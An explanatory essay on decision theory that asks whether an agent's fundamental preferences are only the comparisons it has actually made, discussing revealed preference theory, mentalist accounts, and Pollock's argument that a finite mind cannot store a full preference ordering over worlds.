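# Mentalist accounts of preference: are an agent's fundamental preferences the ones it actually realises?

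## What is a preference in decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, including how the agent's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. The theory's central notion is preference, a comparison of two items as better, worse or equally good in the agent's own view. A traveller who prefers the bus to a taxi may dislike both, and she need not think that others should share her preference.

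Standard decision theory describes an agent by a single ranking of everything the agent might compare. In the limit, the ranking covers every way the whole world could be, and no person has ever gone through such a list. Philosophers disagree about whether the ranking describes anything in the agent's mind and, if it does, how much of the ranking the mind actually contains.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

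Theorists usually start from one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, in symbols A ≽ B, when she ranks A at least as high as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds the other two relations out of this one:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

If neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A, the agent has a preference gap, meaning that she neither prefers one item to the other nor is indifferent between them. Gaps are easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the agent favours neither item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the difference with a person who may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she were indifferent, a small improvement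 to one side would be enough to create a preference, so she would prefer losing the pyramids with a few good carvings saved to losing the panda. If she still cannot say which she prefers with the carvings saved, she has a gap.

An agent's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two alternatives, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in his textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, pictures an agent who writes her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones side by side. Completeness ensures that every alternative has a row, and transitivity ensures that none has more than one. A utility function assigns numbers to the alternatives so that A's number is at least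 as high as B's exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. For a finite set of alternatives, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and its numbers represent only the order of the rows.

Transitivity restricts the comparisons an agent already has. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents poorer. Completeness requires an agent to have a comparison between every two alternatives, and the case for it is weaker. Someone who knows that she likes one of five objects best can choose without ranking the other four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, many philosophers hold that rationality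 governs the judgements an agent makes but does not oblige her to make any. The mathematics does not require completeness either. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard utility theory without assuming that every two alternatives are comparable.

Most decision theorists settle for a weaker requirement, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible. The preferences may have gaps, provided all the gaps could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. There may be more than one way to fill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some have exactly one resolution, typically because the agent has not yet reflected or lacks some piece of knowledge. Others could be resolved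 in several ways, with nothing to determine which. The rest cannot be resolved, because the agent cannot measure the advantages of each option on a common scale.

### What preferences compare

In the simplest case, an agent has preferences between options, the alternatives it can choose among, such as taking the bus or a taxi. But a man may also prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though none of his choices can affect whether one does. Decision theories therefore also include preferences between outcomes, the ways things may turn out. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an option is an act, a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world the agent is unsure about. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. Jeffrey's 1965 theory drops the distinction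 between acts and outcomes and has agents rank propositions, such as the proposition that it rains at noon. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, in this case all the worlds in which it rains at noon. A possible world is a specification of how things might be that includes everything the agent could care about.

Context pushes decision theory towards ranking whole worlds, because a preference between two drinks can depend on the circumstances. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each day. On the second day she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. Her flatmate tries to model her preferences with two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea". He cannot treat her as indifferent, because on each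 day she would have accepted some small inconvenience to keep her drink. Unless he supposes that her tastes changed overnight or that she acted against them, he has to say that she strictly prefers coffee to tea and tea to coffee. By transitivity she then strictly prefers coffee to itself, which is impossible. He can avoid the contradiction by including the meeting in the outcomes, since tea before an important meeting can rank differently from tea on an ordinary morning.

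But Thoma's choice may depend on other circumstances besides the meeting, such as whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she would like to impress is present. Savage's theory also needs more detailed outcomes, because it requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome "I drink lemonade this weekend" has to become "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", and it has to be divided again if the company matters. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* follows the economist Kenneth Arrow on how much detail is enough: the description must include "everything that matters to the agent". If the preference ordering is meant to hold in every situation, each outcome must therefore be a possible world.

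Not every use of the theory needs this much detail. A model of one household's breakfasts needs only the details that could make a difference at breakfast, and some logicians of preference favour smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration. Descriptions can also be too fine. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x seems to have intransitive preferences, but the cycle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as separate items. Any other inconsistency could be removed in the same way. The philosopher John Broome proposes to prevent this by distinguishing two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps the theory from becoming empty, but the theory then needs some independent view of which preferences are rational.

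### Jack's ice cream

Hausman gives the example of Jack, who can have one scoop of ice cream or two. Which he prefers depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, whether his stomach is upset, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to end up on his suit. Without these details, the question "one scoop or two?" has no answer. For his preferences to satisfy the conditions above, Jack must rank complete states of the world, which include the scoops along with everything else.

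Suppose, for simplicity, that Jack cares only about three of these circumstances (dinner, diet and suit) and the number of scoops. The three circumstances are yes-or-no matters, so they can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. With one scoop or two in each case, there are 16 worlds. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 worlds make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Completeness requires Jack to have a preference or be indifferent between the two worlds in every pair.

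Only 8 of the 120 pairs are ones Jack could face at the counter, where his dinner, diet and suit are already fixed and he can choose only the number of scoops. The other 112 compare different circumstances. Half of these hold the number of scoops fixed, such as one scoop in the suit while dieting against one scoop in old clothes after a large dinner. In the other 56, the number of scoops differs as well. It is hard to think of an occasion on which Jack would need most of these comparisons, and he has thought about perhaps two pairs. Suppose he has settled on one scoop after a large dinner and two on an empty stomach, in each case with no diet and no suit to worry about. These two comparisons involve four different worlds, so he can't derive a third from them by transitivity.

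A theorist who describes Jack in the standard way will ascribe to him a complete ordering of all 16 worlds, even though he has worked out only two comparisons between them. Ignoring ties, 16 worlds can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining orderings, so about 5.2 trillion agree with both. Further facts about Jack would reduce that number, and the theorist may have good reasons to favour one ordering for predicting what he will do, but the fact that an ordering fits Jack does not yet show that he has it.

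The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* similarly warn that even when an agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, the probabilities and utilities derived from them need not represent the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The same note replies that these probabilities and utilities are probably the best explanation of the preferences, and that this is a reason to take them as real. This reply is fair when the agent already has the full set of preferences, as Savage's theorem assumes. It is weaker in Jack's case, because he has never formed most of the preferences that the ordering would explain.

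If only the comparisons Jack has made count as preferences, he has two preferences and 118 gaps. If the whole ordering counts, he has a preference or indifference on all 120 pairs. Which comparisons count depends in part on what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that preference ascriptions only redescribe actual or hypothetical choices, whereas mentalists hold that they describe real mental states that help to cause choices. The 118 comparisons Jack has not made are most awkward for mentalists.

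### Two senses of "fundamental"

The answer also depends on which preferences are fundamental, a word with two meanings in this literature. One meaning concerns which concepts come first in the theory. Economists once held that a person preferred X to Y because X gave her more pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to start with preference and construct utility as a number to reflect it. Thoma has this meaning in mind when she calls preference a "more basic concept" than utility.

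The theory can also treat comparisons of worlds as more basic than comparisons of ordinary things. Many logicians of preference derive a preference between everyday states of affairs from preferences between the worlds in which they hold. In Jeffrey's theory the value of a proposition p is an average over the different ways in which p could be true, each weighted by its probability given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

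Suppose that two scoops are worth 3 to Jack on an empty stomach and −1 after a large dinner. He thinks it 25 per cent likely, given that he has two scoops, that he will have eaten a large dinner. The value of "Jack has two scoops" then comes from the values of these two more detailed propositions, weighted by their probabilities: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2.

In the other sense of the word, a fundamental preference is one that does not derive from the agent's other preferences or evaluations. Thoma uses the word this way when she writes of the "more fundamental conative attitudes" behind a pattern of preferences. Conative attitudes are desire-like ones, such as a liking for the taste of coffee or a wish to stay calm. She claims that if people form attitudes to finely described outcomes at all, they do so at least partly because of these simpler attitudes. On that account, Jack prefers one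 scoop after a large dinner because he likes ice cream and dislikes feeling overfull. His preference between the two worlds derives from these attitudes, so it is not fundamental in this sense, even though the theory starts from it.

The dispute about which preferences an agent really has concerns the second meaning. According to the realised-state view, an agent's fundamental preferences are only the preference states it actually has. According to the implied-ordering view, an agent also has the preferences that an ideal completion of its attitudes would contain. This report uses both names for convenience, and they are not established terms in the literature.

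## What do mentalists claim, and why not define preference by choice?

The 118 comparisons that Jack has not made are hardly a problem for a behaviourist. If a preference ordering only summarises what an agent chooses or would choose, Jack need not have the ordering in his head, just as a planet need not contain the equation of its orbit. Many economists have held a view of this kind, known as revealed preference theory. Mentalists have several arguments against it, some better than others, but even the good ones don't settle how many of the 120 preferences Jack has.

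### Revealed preference theory

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces the theory to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. By then, economists had replaced measurable pleasure with an ordering of alternatives, but Samuelson thought preferences were unobservable too. He wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. He derived part of it, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest by adding further restrictions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict unobserved choices from observed ones.

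Suppose a café customer chooses coffee when coffee, tea and juice are available, and tea when the coffee has run out. Only one strict ranking fits both choices: coffee, then tea, then juice. It predicts that she will choose coffee when the tea has run out, although nobody has seen her in that situation. Inferring a ranking this way requires consistent choices. One standard condition, contraction consistency, is that an agent who chooses an item from a menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that still includes it. If an agent's choices from every menu satisfy all the standard conditions, exactly one preference ordering matches them. Dietrich and List (2016) concede in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the ordering then contains no information that the choices do not.

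The name "revealed preference theory" covers a research programme, a claim about evidence and a claim about what preferences are. The claim about evidence is that economists should test their theories only against choices. An economist can accept this and still think that choices are evidence of something mental, which, as Dietrich and List point out, is what the word "revealed" suggests. Behaviourists make the stronger claim, about what preferences are, that preference relations describe only patterns in choice. Beck stresses that this claim applies only to "preference" as a technical term in economics. An economist who accepts it can, without contradiction, tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind.

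Behaviourists have good reasons to define preference by choice. Choices are most of the data economists have, so equating preference with choice avoids an uncertain inference about minds. It also lets economists leave the mental causes of choice unspecified. According to Beck, Thoma (2020) claims in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that this keeps economics clearly separate from psychology and neuroscience, protects the theory if a particular account of how people decide proves false, and lets it apply whatever process produced the choice. A shopper may buy the same loaf out of habit, on impulse or after comparing prices, and one formalism describes all three purchases. Economists also apply the formalism to firms and non-human animals. A theorist can model a pigeon's choices between two feeders without deciding whether the pigeon compares anything.

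Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially radical version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, a theorist who ascribes an ordering to Jack makes no claim about his psychology, and so cannot misdescribe it.

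### Outcomes nobody can choose between

Hausman's main objection comes from game theory. Suppose Ann chooses which street to eat on, and Bob then chooses the restaurant. North Street has an Italian and an Indian restaurant, and South Street has a Thai and a French one. To decide well, Ann has to work out which restaurant Bob would pick on each street and compare the two. A game theorist assigns both players utilities for all four restaurants, and so ascribes to each a preference or indifference on all six pairs. But each player in effect chooses between only one pair. Ann never chooses between Italian and Indian food, because Bob does that. If they go north, Bob never chooses between Thai and French food, although Ann's decision depended on which he would have picked.

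Hausman argues that if preferences were choices, Ann would have no preferences among the outcomes that only Bob can choose between, and the theorist could not define the game. Elections raise the same problem. A preference about who wins usually explains a person's vote, but no single voter chooses the winner. A voter's earlier choice between two other candidates helps predict her next vote only insofar as it is evidence of what she thinks of the current candidates and their policies.

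A behaviourist can reply that Ann prefers Italian to Indian food if she would choose Italian when offered both. Behaviourists need hypothetical choices anyway, because definitions based only on actual choices fail. Hausman considers someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, she has no preference. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, she prefers toast, but she also prefers bran flakes, because she has never chosen toast over them. Jack would be in the same position on the 112 pairs he could never face at the counter.

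Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice. He says that to make this prediction, the theorist has to ascribe to the agent a present disposition to choose toast if she came to believe she had the choice. He regards a disposition that depends on belief in this way as a mentalist preference. That step needs more argument, because an agent can be disposed to choose toast without ever having compared it with bran flakes, and a behaviourist can accept that she has the disposition without saying what in her underlies it. The objection does show that the preferences in a game go far beyond those the players' choices reveal.

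Hypothetical choices have limits too. Ann may care about letting Bob pick the restaurant. If she could pick it herself, she would no longer be letting him pick, so the choice meant to reveal her preference would replace one of the outcomes with another. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, claims more broadly, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

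### False beliefs

An agent can also choose something she doesn't prefer because she is mistaken about her options. Beck uses the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what she does next time. To infer a preference from a choice, the observer needs to know what the agent believes, which would be unnecessary if preferences were simply choices.

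Thoma grants that the behaviourist must appeal to the agent's beliefs, but only in describing the options. On this view, Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream over an empty spoon, even though it was wasabi. According to Beck, Thoma requires such descriptions to fit what the agent believes about her options and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change her choice. Preference is then still defined by what the agent does or would choose among options described in this way.

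Beck objects that the features that change an agent's choices are the same ones her motives respond to. A theorist who followed Thoma would therefore look for the same information as one who described the options by the agent's preferences, only under another name. But a behaviourist can find out whether a feature changes choices by varying it, without taking any view about motives. She could also say that by "caring about a feature" she means only responding to it in one's choices.

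Hausman raises a harder problem, which is that theorists have to discover what agents believe and often do so by assuming something about what agents want. For example, an observer infers that Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado by assuming that hardly anyone wants a spoonful of wasabi. If that assumption concerns a mental state, the behaviourist has relied on mentalist preferences. Thoma could leave it to psychologists to ascribe beliefs. Economists would then keep a behavioural notion of preference, but they could no longer claim to work from choices alone. Sam's mistake refutes the view that preference is simply observed choice, but it is much less damaging to Thoma's version.

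### Whether preferences explain choices

If preferring x is the same as choosing x, then "David chose x because he preferred it" means that he chose it because he chose it. Since nothing causes itself, preferences could not be among the causes of choice, although economists often cite them as causes. Hausman adds that explanation becomes trivial whenever preferences cover only the immediate objects of choice. We could explain any choice David made only by saying that he preferred it to the alternatives. Economists avoid this by deriving preferences among actions from preferences among their consequences and beliefs about how likely those consequences are. For example, David takes the early train because he prefers arriving on time and expects delays. This explanation is not trivial, because it cites a preference about something other than the train he chose. The same preference also explains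 why he takes the later train when he expects no delays.

Mentalists face a milder form of the same problem. Hausman defines preference to include every influence on choice other than beliefs and constraints. On this definition, nobody can choose against her preferences, and learning that someone chose what she preferred is not very informative. Beck accepts that preferences explain single choices poorly but argues that they explain large sets of choices better.

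Thoma's coffee drinker switches to tea before important meetings. An economist who observed her only on days without one would always see her take coffee. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarise these choices perfectly, but it would be false as a claim about the process that produces them, because that process would yield tea on the day of a meeting. For a mentalist, ascribing a utility function rules out some, but not all, of the processes that could produce the choices. Beck connects this with what the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a program explanation, which cites a high-level property to narrow down the possible causal histories of an event.

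The coffee example is an objection to behaviourists who count only actual choices. A behaviourist who also counts hypothetical choices would reject the utility function too, since the drinker would choose tea before a meeting. She and the mentalist still disagree about whether anything in the drinker makes that hypothetical true. The mentalist thinks that something does, and that "preference" refers to it. The behaviourist takes preference to be just the pattern of choices, so she can say little about why the pattern holds.

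### The comparison with physics

Dietrich and List want to persuade economists who care only about choice, not psychology for its own sake. They point out that scientists routinely distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to find out how a society lived, and physicists infer the presence of electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber. Economists could likewise use only choices as evidence and still have a theory about mental states.

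Their positive argument uses the idea of an ontological commitment. A model of a theory is, roughly, a way the world could be if the theory were true. The theory is committed to whatever appears in all of its models, leaving aside those that depart too far from the intended interpretation. Particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson in this sense long before anyone detected one. The argument then runs:

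1. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, people should provisionally treat as real whatever the best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So people should provisionally treat these relations or functions as corresponding to something real.

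A sceptic might accept that preferences correspond to something real but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List reply that one feature of every mental state is the role it plays for the agent. Preferences motivate actions, for example, and beliefs represent the world. Whatever plays the motivating role is therefore at least a good candidate for a mental state.

In an example from Amartya Sen, a man takes the largest apple he can at home. As a dinner guest, he takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, and the small apple when offered only the medium and small ones. This violates contraction consistency, so no ranking of the apples fits his choices. He may have complicated preferences about apples in particular contexts, such as a liking for the second-largest one on the plate. Or he may simply prefer large apples but follow a rule of politeness that stops him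 from taking the largest. If the two explanations imply the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer have to treat them as one. Dietrich and List think the explanations attribute different mental processes to him, and that further evidence could decide between them.

A behaviourist can accept part of that evidence, because if the explanations predict different choices in some new situation, they were never equivalent in her sense. But Dietrich and List also mention what the guest would truthfully say if asked for his reasons. His answer could favour one explanation even if none of his choices did, and a behaviourist has no good ground for ignoring it.

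The argument's premises are open to challenge. Some philosophers of science accept that a theory is right about everything observable and suspend judgement about the rest. Someone who takes this attitude to electrons can take it to preferences too, although few economists would want to go that far. The first premise depends on which theories turn out to be best. Dietrich and List insist that a good theory of choice need not involve maximising anything, and they cite Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing and Gerd Gigerenzer's work on simple decision rules as legitimate rivals. If one of these rivals turned out to be best, people would still have mental states that guide choice, but those states might not form an ordering. Hausman agrees that preferences are real but rejects the comparison with electrons. He thinks preferences are part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs, and need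 no scientific inference to support them.

The standard theory gives Jack a complete ordering of 16 worlds in every one of its models, so the definition, taken literally, commits the theory to all 120 pairwise comparisons. Dietrich and List do not draw this conclusion. They allow that a theory may simplify or idealise real mental states, as a physical theory may simplify a planet by treating it as a perfect sphere. Their argument supports the claim that something in Jack corresponds to his preferences, but it does not determine which of the 120 comparisons belong to his real mental state and which belong to the simplification.

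### Why not brain processes?

If preferences are real and help to cause choices, neuroscience might be expected to eventually replace them with descriptions of the brain, as some radical neuroeconomists hope. Dietrich and List accept these neuroeconomists' starting point, that the physical facts determine all the others, including facts about what people prefer. But they deny that the best explanation of a choice must therefore be physical.

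Their example is a cat that walks into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. One could try to explain this by tracing the stimuli that reach the cat, how its neurons respond and how its muscles move, or one could say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and easier to adapt. If the owner lets the cat smell food in the living room, anyone can predict that it will go there instead, whereas the neural account would need an enormous amount of new information.

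The example draws on an argument that Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam made in the 1970s. Brain states are related to mental states in such a complex way that the brain states underlying one kind of mental state may not form a kind that a neuroscientist would recognise. A generalisation about people who prefer coffee therefore need not correspond to any manageable generalisation about neurons. Dietrich and List still welcome evidence from the brain where it helps to decide between psychological theories. They think Gul and Pesendorfer had a reasonable case for a "brainless" economics but mistook it for a case for a "mindless" one. If preferences belong to the psychological level, we can credit Jack with a preference between two worlds without first finding a separate trace in his brain for that pair.

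### What kind of mental state?

Mentalists disagree about which mental state a preference is. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman defines it as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it ranks things in a way that influences choice, subjective because it ranks them as the agent understands them, and total because it takes in everything the agent finds relevant. If Jill ranks two jobs only by how much she would enjoy them, but she also cares about a promise to her uncle, that ranking is partial. Her preference also takes the promise into account. In everyday speech people sometimes contrast what they prefer with what they think they ought to do, but Hausman argues that economists cannot use the word this way. They assume that preferences, given beliefs and constraints, determine choice, so preferences must include every consideration that moves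 the agent.

A total evaluation need not be careful or well informed, and part of it may rest on a whim. Preferences can also be total without being complete, that is, without covering every alternative. Jack's preference for one scoop after a large dinner is total if it reflects everything he finds relevant to those two worlds, even if he has no preference about any others. Hausman denies that people can form complete preferences over all the alternatives they might face. He treats completeness as an idealisation that works tolerably well when there are few alternatives, as when a buyer has narrowed her search to a short list of cars.

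The philosopher Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), takes preferences to be judgements that one prospect is more desirable than another, all things considered. He has in mind someone deciding what to do. She usually tries to work out which option is actually desirable, rather than looking inward to measure her desires, and she can get it wrong. Bradley allows an observer who wants to explain her behaviour to treat her preferences instead as relative strengths of desire, which need not result from any conscious judgement.

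Dietrich and List identify mental states by their functional role, which for preferences is to motivate action. They leave open whether playing this role is what makes a state a preference or only a sign that it is one. Either way, the inner workings can vary. Beck argues that this provides the generality behaviourists wanted, because a state produced by habit can play the same role as one produced by deliberation. Hausman, by contrast, concedes that his account applies only to human preferences, and that animals and committees may have preferences of a different sort. Thoma and Francesco Guala question whether the preferences of decision theory are mental states at all.

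### From mentalism to the realised-state view

Mentalism alone does not imply that Jack has no preferences about the 118 pairs he has not considered. It implies this only if he is also in no mental state concerning those pairs. Whether he is depends on what it takes to be in the relevant state, which the three accounts leave open.

Bradley comes closest. He counts an agent's preferences as incomplete when she has not made up her mind, for instance because cognitive limits have kept her from thinking about the matter. If every judgement is a conscious act, Jack has made two judgements and has 118 gaps in his preferences. But Bradley also suggests that judgements need not be conscious. If they can be implicit in other judgements, Jack may have made some he has never thought about. Hausman's definition describes what a preference must take into account but doesn't specify whether Jack must have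 gone through the comparison.

A functional account can even imply that people have preferences about things they have never considered. Beck proposes that the coffee drinker's preference might be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on an ordinary day and tea before a meeting, including parts that are inactive today and parts she could not report. On this proposal, she can already prefer tea before meetings on a day when she has no meeting and has not thought of one. Jack could likewise have preferences about suits and diets that he has never considered, if the mechanism that will settle those questions already exists in him.

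Mentalism is also neutral on the realised-state view's claim about which preferences are fundamental. Bradley treats preference as more basic than utility, but that is a point about the order of concepts in the theory. He also thinks that agents form preferences on the basis of reasons, so a preference can be a real mental state and still derive from other attitudes. Hausman similarly derives preferences among actions from preferences among their consequences. Neither Bradley nor Hausman claims that an agent's fundamental preferences are only the preference states it actually has, and neither do Dietrich and List. A mentalist could consistently reject that claim and say that the attitudes an agent actually has already fix its preferences about pairs of options it has never considered.

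The most promising argument from mentalism to the stricter thesis is about causation. Mentalists believe in preferences largely because preferences help cause choices, and a comparison that Jack has never made has not caused any of his choices. Dietrich and List also hold that theorists should postulate no more than the best explanation needs, and two preferences may be enough to explain everything Jack has done at the counter. But a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. In the same way, Jack may already be disposed to prefer one scoop in old clothes to two in his suit as soon as someone asks. Whether this means he has the preference now depends on whether his present attitudes determine the answer or he would have to make it up on the spot. Even if they do determine it, it is still an open question whether a tacit preference, one he has not recorded but could quickly derive, counts as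 a state he is actually in.

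## Could a finite mind store a preference ordering over worlds?

Jack can have tacit preferences about the 118 pairs he has not considered only if something already in him determines them. The simplest candidate is the ordering itself, stored in memory as a list from the best world to the worst. Jack could easily remember a list of sixteen worlds, but those come from only four yes-or-no features, and each further feature doubles the number of worlds. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that in a realistic environment the list would be too long for any brain, so an agent must compute its preferences from something more compact. He is right that the list would be too long, but his argument that the more compact thing has to be a set of numbers is weaker.

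### The counting argument

Pollock's agents, human or artificial, choose between plans. Most plans could turn out in several ways, so the agent multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the products. This requires a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one result is than another. People can't find these numbers by introspection, but they can often tell which of two things they prefer. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved that a rich enough preference ranking that includes wagers determines a cardinal scale, except for its zero and unit. So perhaps an agent could store only a preference ranking and calculate the numbers when it needs them, but Pollock argues that nobody could build such an agent.

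Pollock supposes that 300 features, each with two possible values, are enough to describe the world. He thinks the true number is much higher, but even 300 features combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. He puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁷⁸. Even if an agent could use every particle to record one world, it could list only about one world in two trillion.

The ranking Pollock has in mind would be even longer, because it also includes partial descriptions of worlds, which he calls situation-types. One example is "I have a dish of vanilla ice cream", which leaves everything else about the world open. Each of the 300 features gives two simple situation-types, one for each value, and all the others are conjunctions of these 600. Pollock counts 2⁶⁰⁰ conjunctions, but some are impossible because they give a single feature both values. Excluding those leaves 3³⁰⁰,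 or about 10¹⁴³.

Pollock then considers leaving out descriptions that contain nothing the agent values. This would barely shorten the ranking, even though the agent is indifferent to most facts, because a neutral fact can still be part of a description that has value. If Jack values ice cream, he also values ice cream while an even number of cars are parked outside, and the longer description needs its own place in the ranking. Pollock supposes that only 30 of the 600 simple situation-types have value and calculates that about one description in 10¹⁸ drops out. With 30 valued items the figure should be about one in a billion, which is still too few to shorten the list much.

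Jack can then shorten the list much further by storing a place for ice cream alone and assuming that adding a neutral fact changes nothing. He stores a longer description only when the added fact makes a difference. But he still has to list combinations of valued items, because he cannot work out where ice cream with a dill pickle ranks from where each ranks alone. According to Pollock, 30 valued items leave 2⁶⁰ entries, which he gives as about 8 × 10¹⁹. He thinks people must have at least 150 valued items, and probably many more. By his count, 150 would leave 2³⁰⁰ entries.

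### Does the conclusion survive correction?

Two of these figures are wrong. The number 2⁶⁰ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, roughly a seventieth of the figure Pollock gives. He also doubles the number of valued items before counting their combinations, so that 30 becomes 60 and 150 becomes 300. Taken literally, 30 valued items have 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. He may instead mean 30 features that matter to the agent whichever value they take, which would give 60 valued situation-types. Even then, there would be only 3³⁰ consistent descriptions, about 2 × 10¹⁴, because no world contains both values of a feature.

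The correction matters because Pollock compares the list with human memory. He cites a 1986 paper by Landauer for a capacity of around 10⁹ bits and says that his 2⁶⁰ entries exceed it by many orders of magnitude. Storing the order of a billion combinations would also exceed that capacity, though less obviously, because each entry takes more than one bit to place. A list of n items has n! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(n!) bits. The following table gives approximate results, treating each valued feature as either present or absent.

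| Valued features | Combinations | Bits needed to store their order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,800 |
| 25 | 34 million | 790 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 31 billion |
| 150 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |

With 30 valued features, the ranking is about 30 times too big for the memory Pollock assumes. He claims a much wider margin, but with 150 features the ranking is impossible to store by any standard. This result doesn't depend much on the memory estimate, for which Pollock relies on a single source. A memory of 10⁹ bits that held nothing else could fit a ranking over 25 valued features, and a memory a million times larger could fit only 44. Since each new feature more than doubles the size of the ranking, an agent that cares about a hundred separate things cannot store its preferences in this form.

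Pollock thinks people do have these preferences but compute them from something else. It takes a separate argument, however, to establish whether someone already has a preference that she could compute but hasn't.

### Storing numbers and exceptions

Pollock proposes that the agent store a number for each simple item it values and add the numbers when items occur together. He calls this store an evaluative database. Suppose vanilla ice cream is worth 5 to Jack and a dill pickle 1, so by default the two together are worth 6. But ice cream straight after a pickle is unpleasant, so Jack stores an exception that gives the combination its own value, say −2.

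To find the value of any description, Jack then follows a few rules. If no part of it has a stored value, its value is 0. A stored value for a combination overrides the values of its parts, so he uses −2 for the pickle and ice cream and ignores the 5 and the 1. He adds the values of combinations that have nothing in common. If a comfortable chair is worth 2, having the pickle and ice cream in a comfortable chair is worth −2 + 2 = 0.

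When two stored combinations overlap, adding them would count the shared part twice, so Jack subtracts it once. Let A be the ice cream, B the pickle and C the company of a friend, and suppose he has also stored a value of 8 for ice cream with a friend. Then:

V(A & B & C) = V(A & B) + V(A & C) − V(A) = −2 + 8 − 5 = 1

Where more combinations overlap, Pollock adds the single values, subtracts what each pair shares, adds back what each triple shares, and so on, as one does when counting the members of overlapping sets. He assigns a formula instead of a single number to a feature that varies continuously, such as how far away the ice cream is. A ranking would need infinitely many entries to cover such a feature.

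Pollock offers these as rules for retrieving values, not as claims about what is valuable. If Jack hates the combination of the pickle, the ice cream and the friend, he can correct the database by storing another exception. But each exception takes up space, and if every combination were an exception, the database would be as long as the ranking. The proposal saves space only if the value of a combination is usually the sum of the values of its features.

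They can depart from addition quite often before this becomes a problem. With 150 valued features there are 11,175 pairs and 551,300 triples. If Jack needed a separate value for each pair and triple as well as each single feature, he would have 562,625 entries. At a generous 50 bits each, they would take up less than 3 per cent of a 10⁹-bit memory. The saving disappears only if large groups of features regularly interact in ways that can't be predicted from any smaller group.

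Pollock also gives a reason to expect addition to work. He holds that the value of a state is the amount of satisfaction it causes over time, and people normally assume that a causal process will keep working when they learn more about the situation. Someone who knows that ice cream gives her pleasure assumes that it will still do so on a Tuesday. The pickle is a case of interference, where one state stops the process that another would have set off. This reasoning makes addition a sensible guess for an agent who knows nothing about a particular combination, but it gives less support to the claim that the guess is usually right, which depends on what the agent likes and how those things affect one another.

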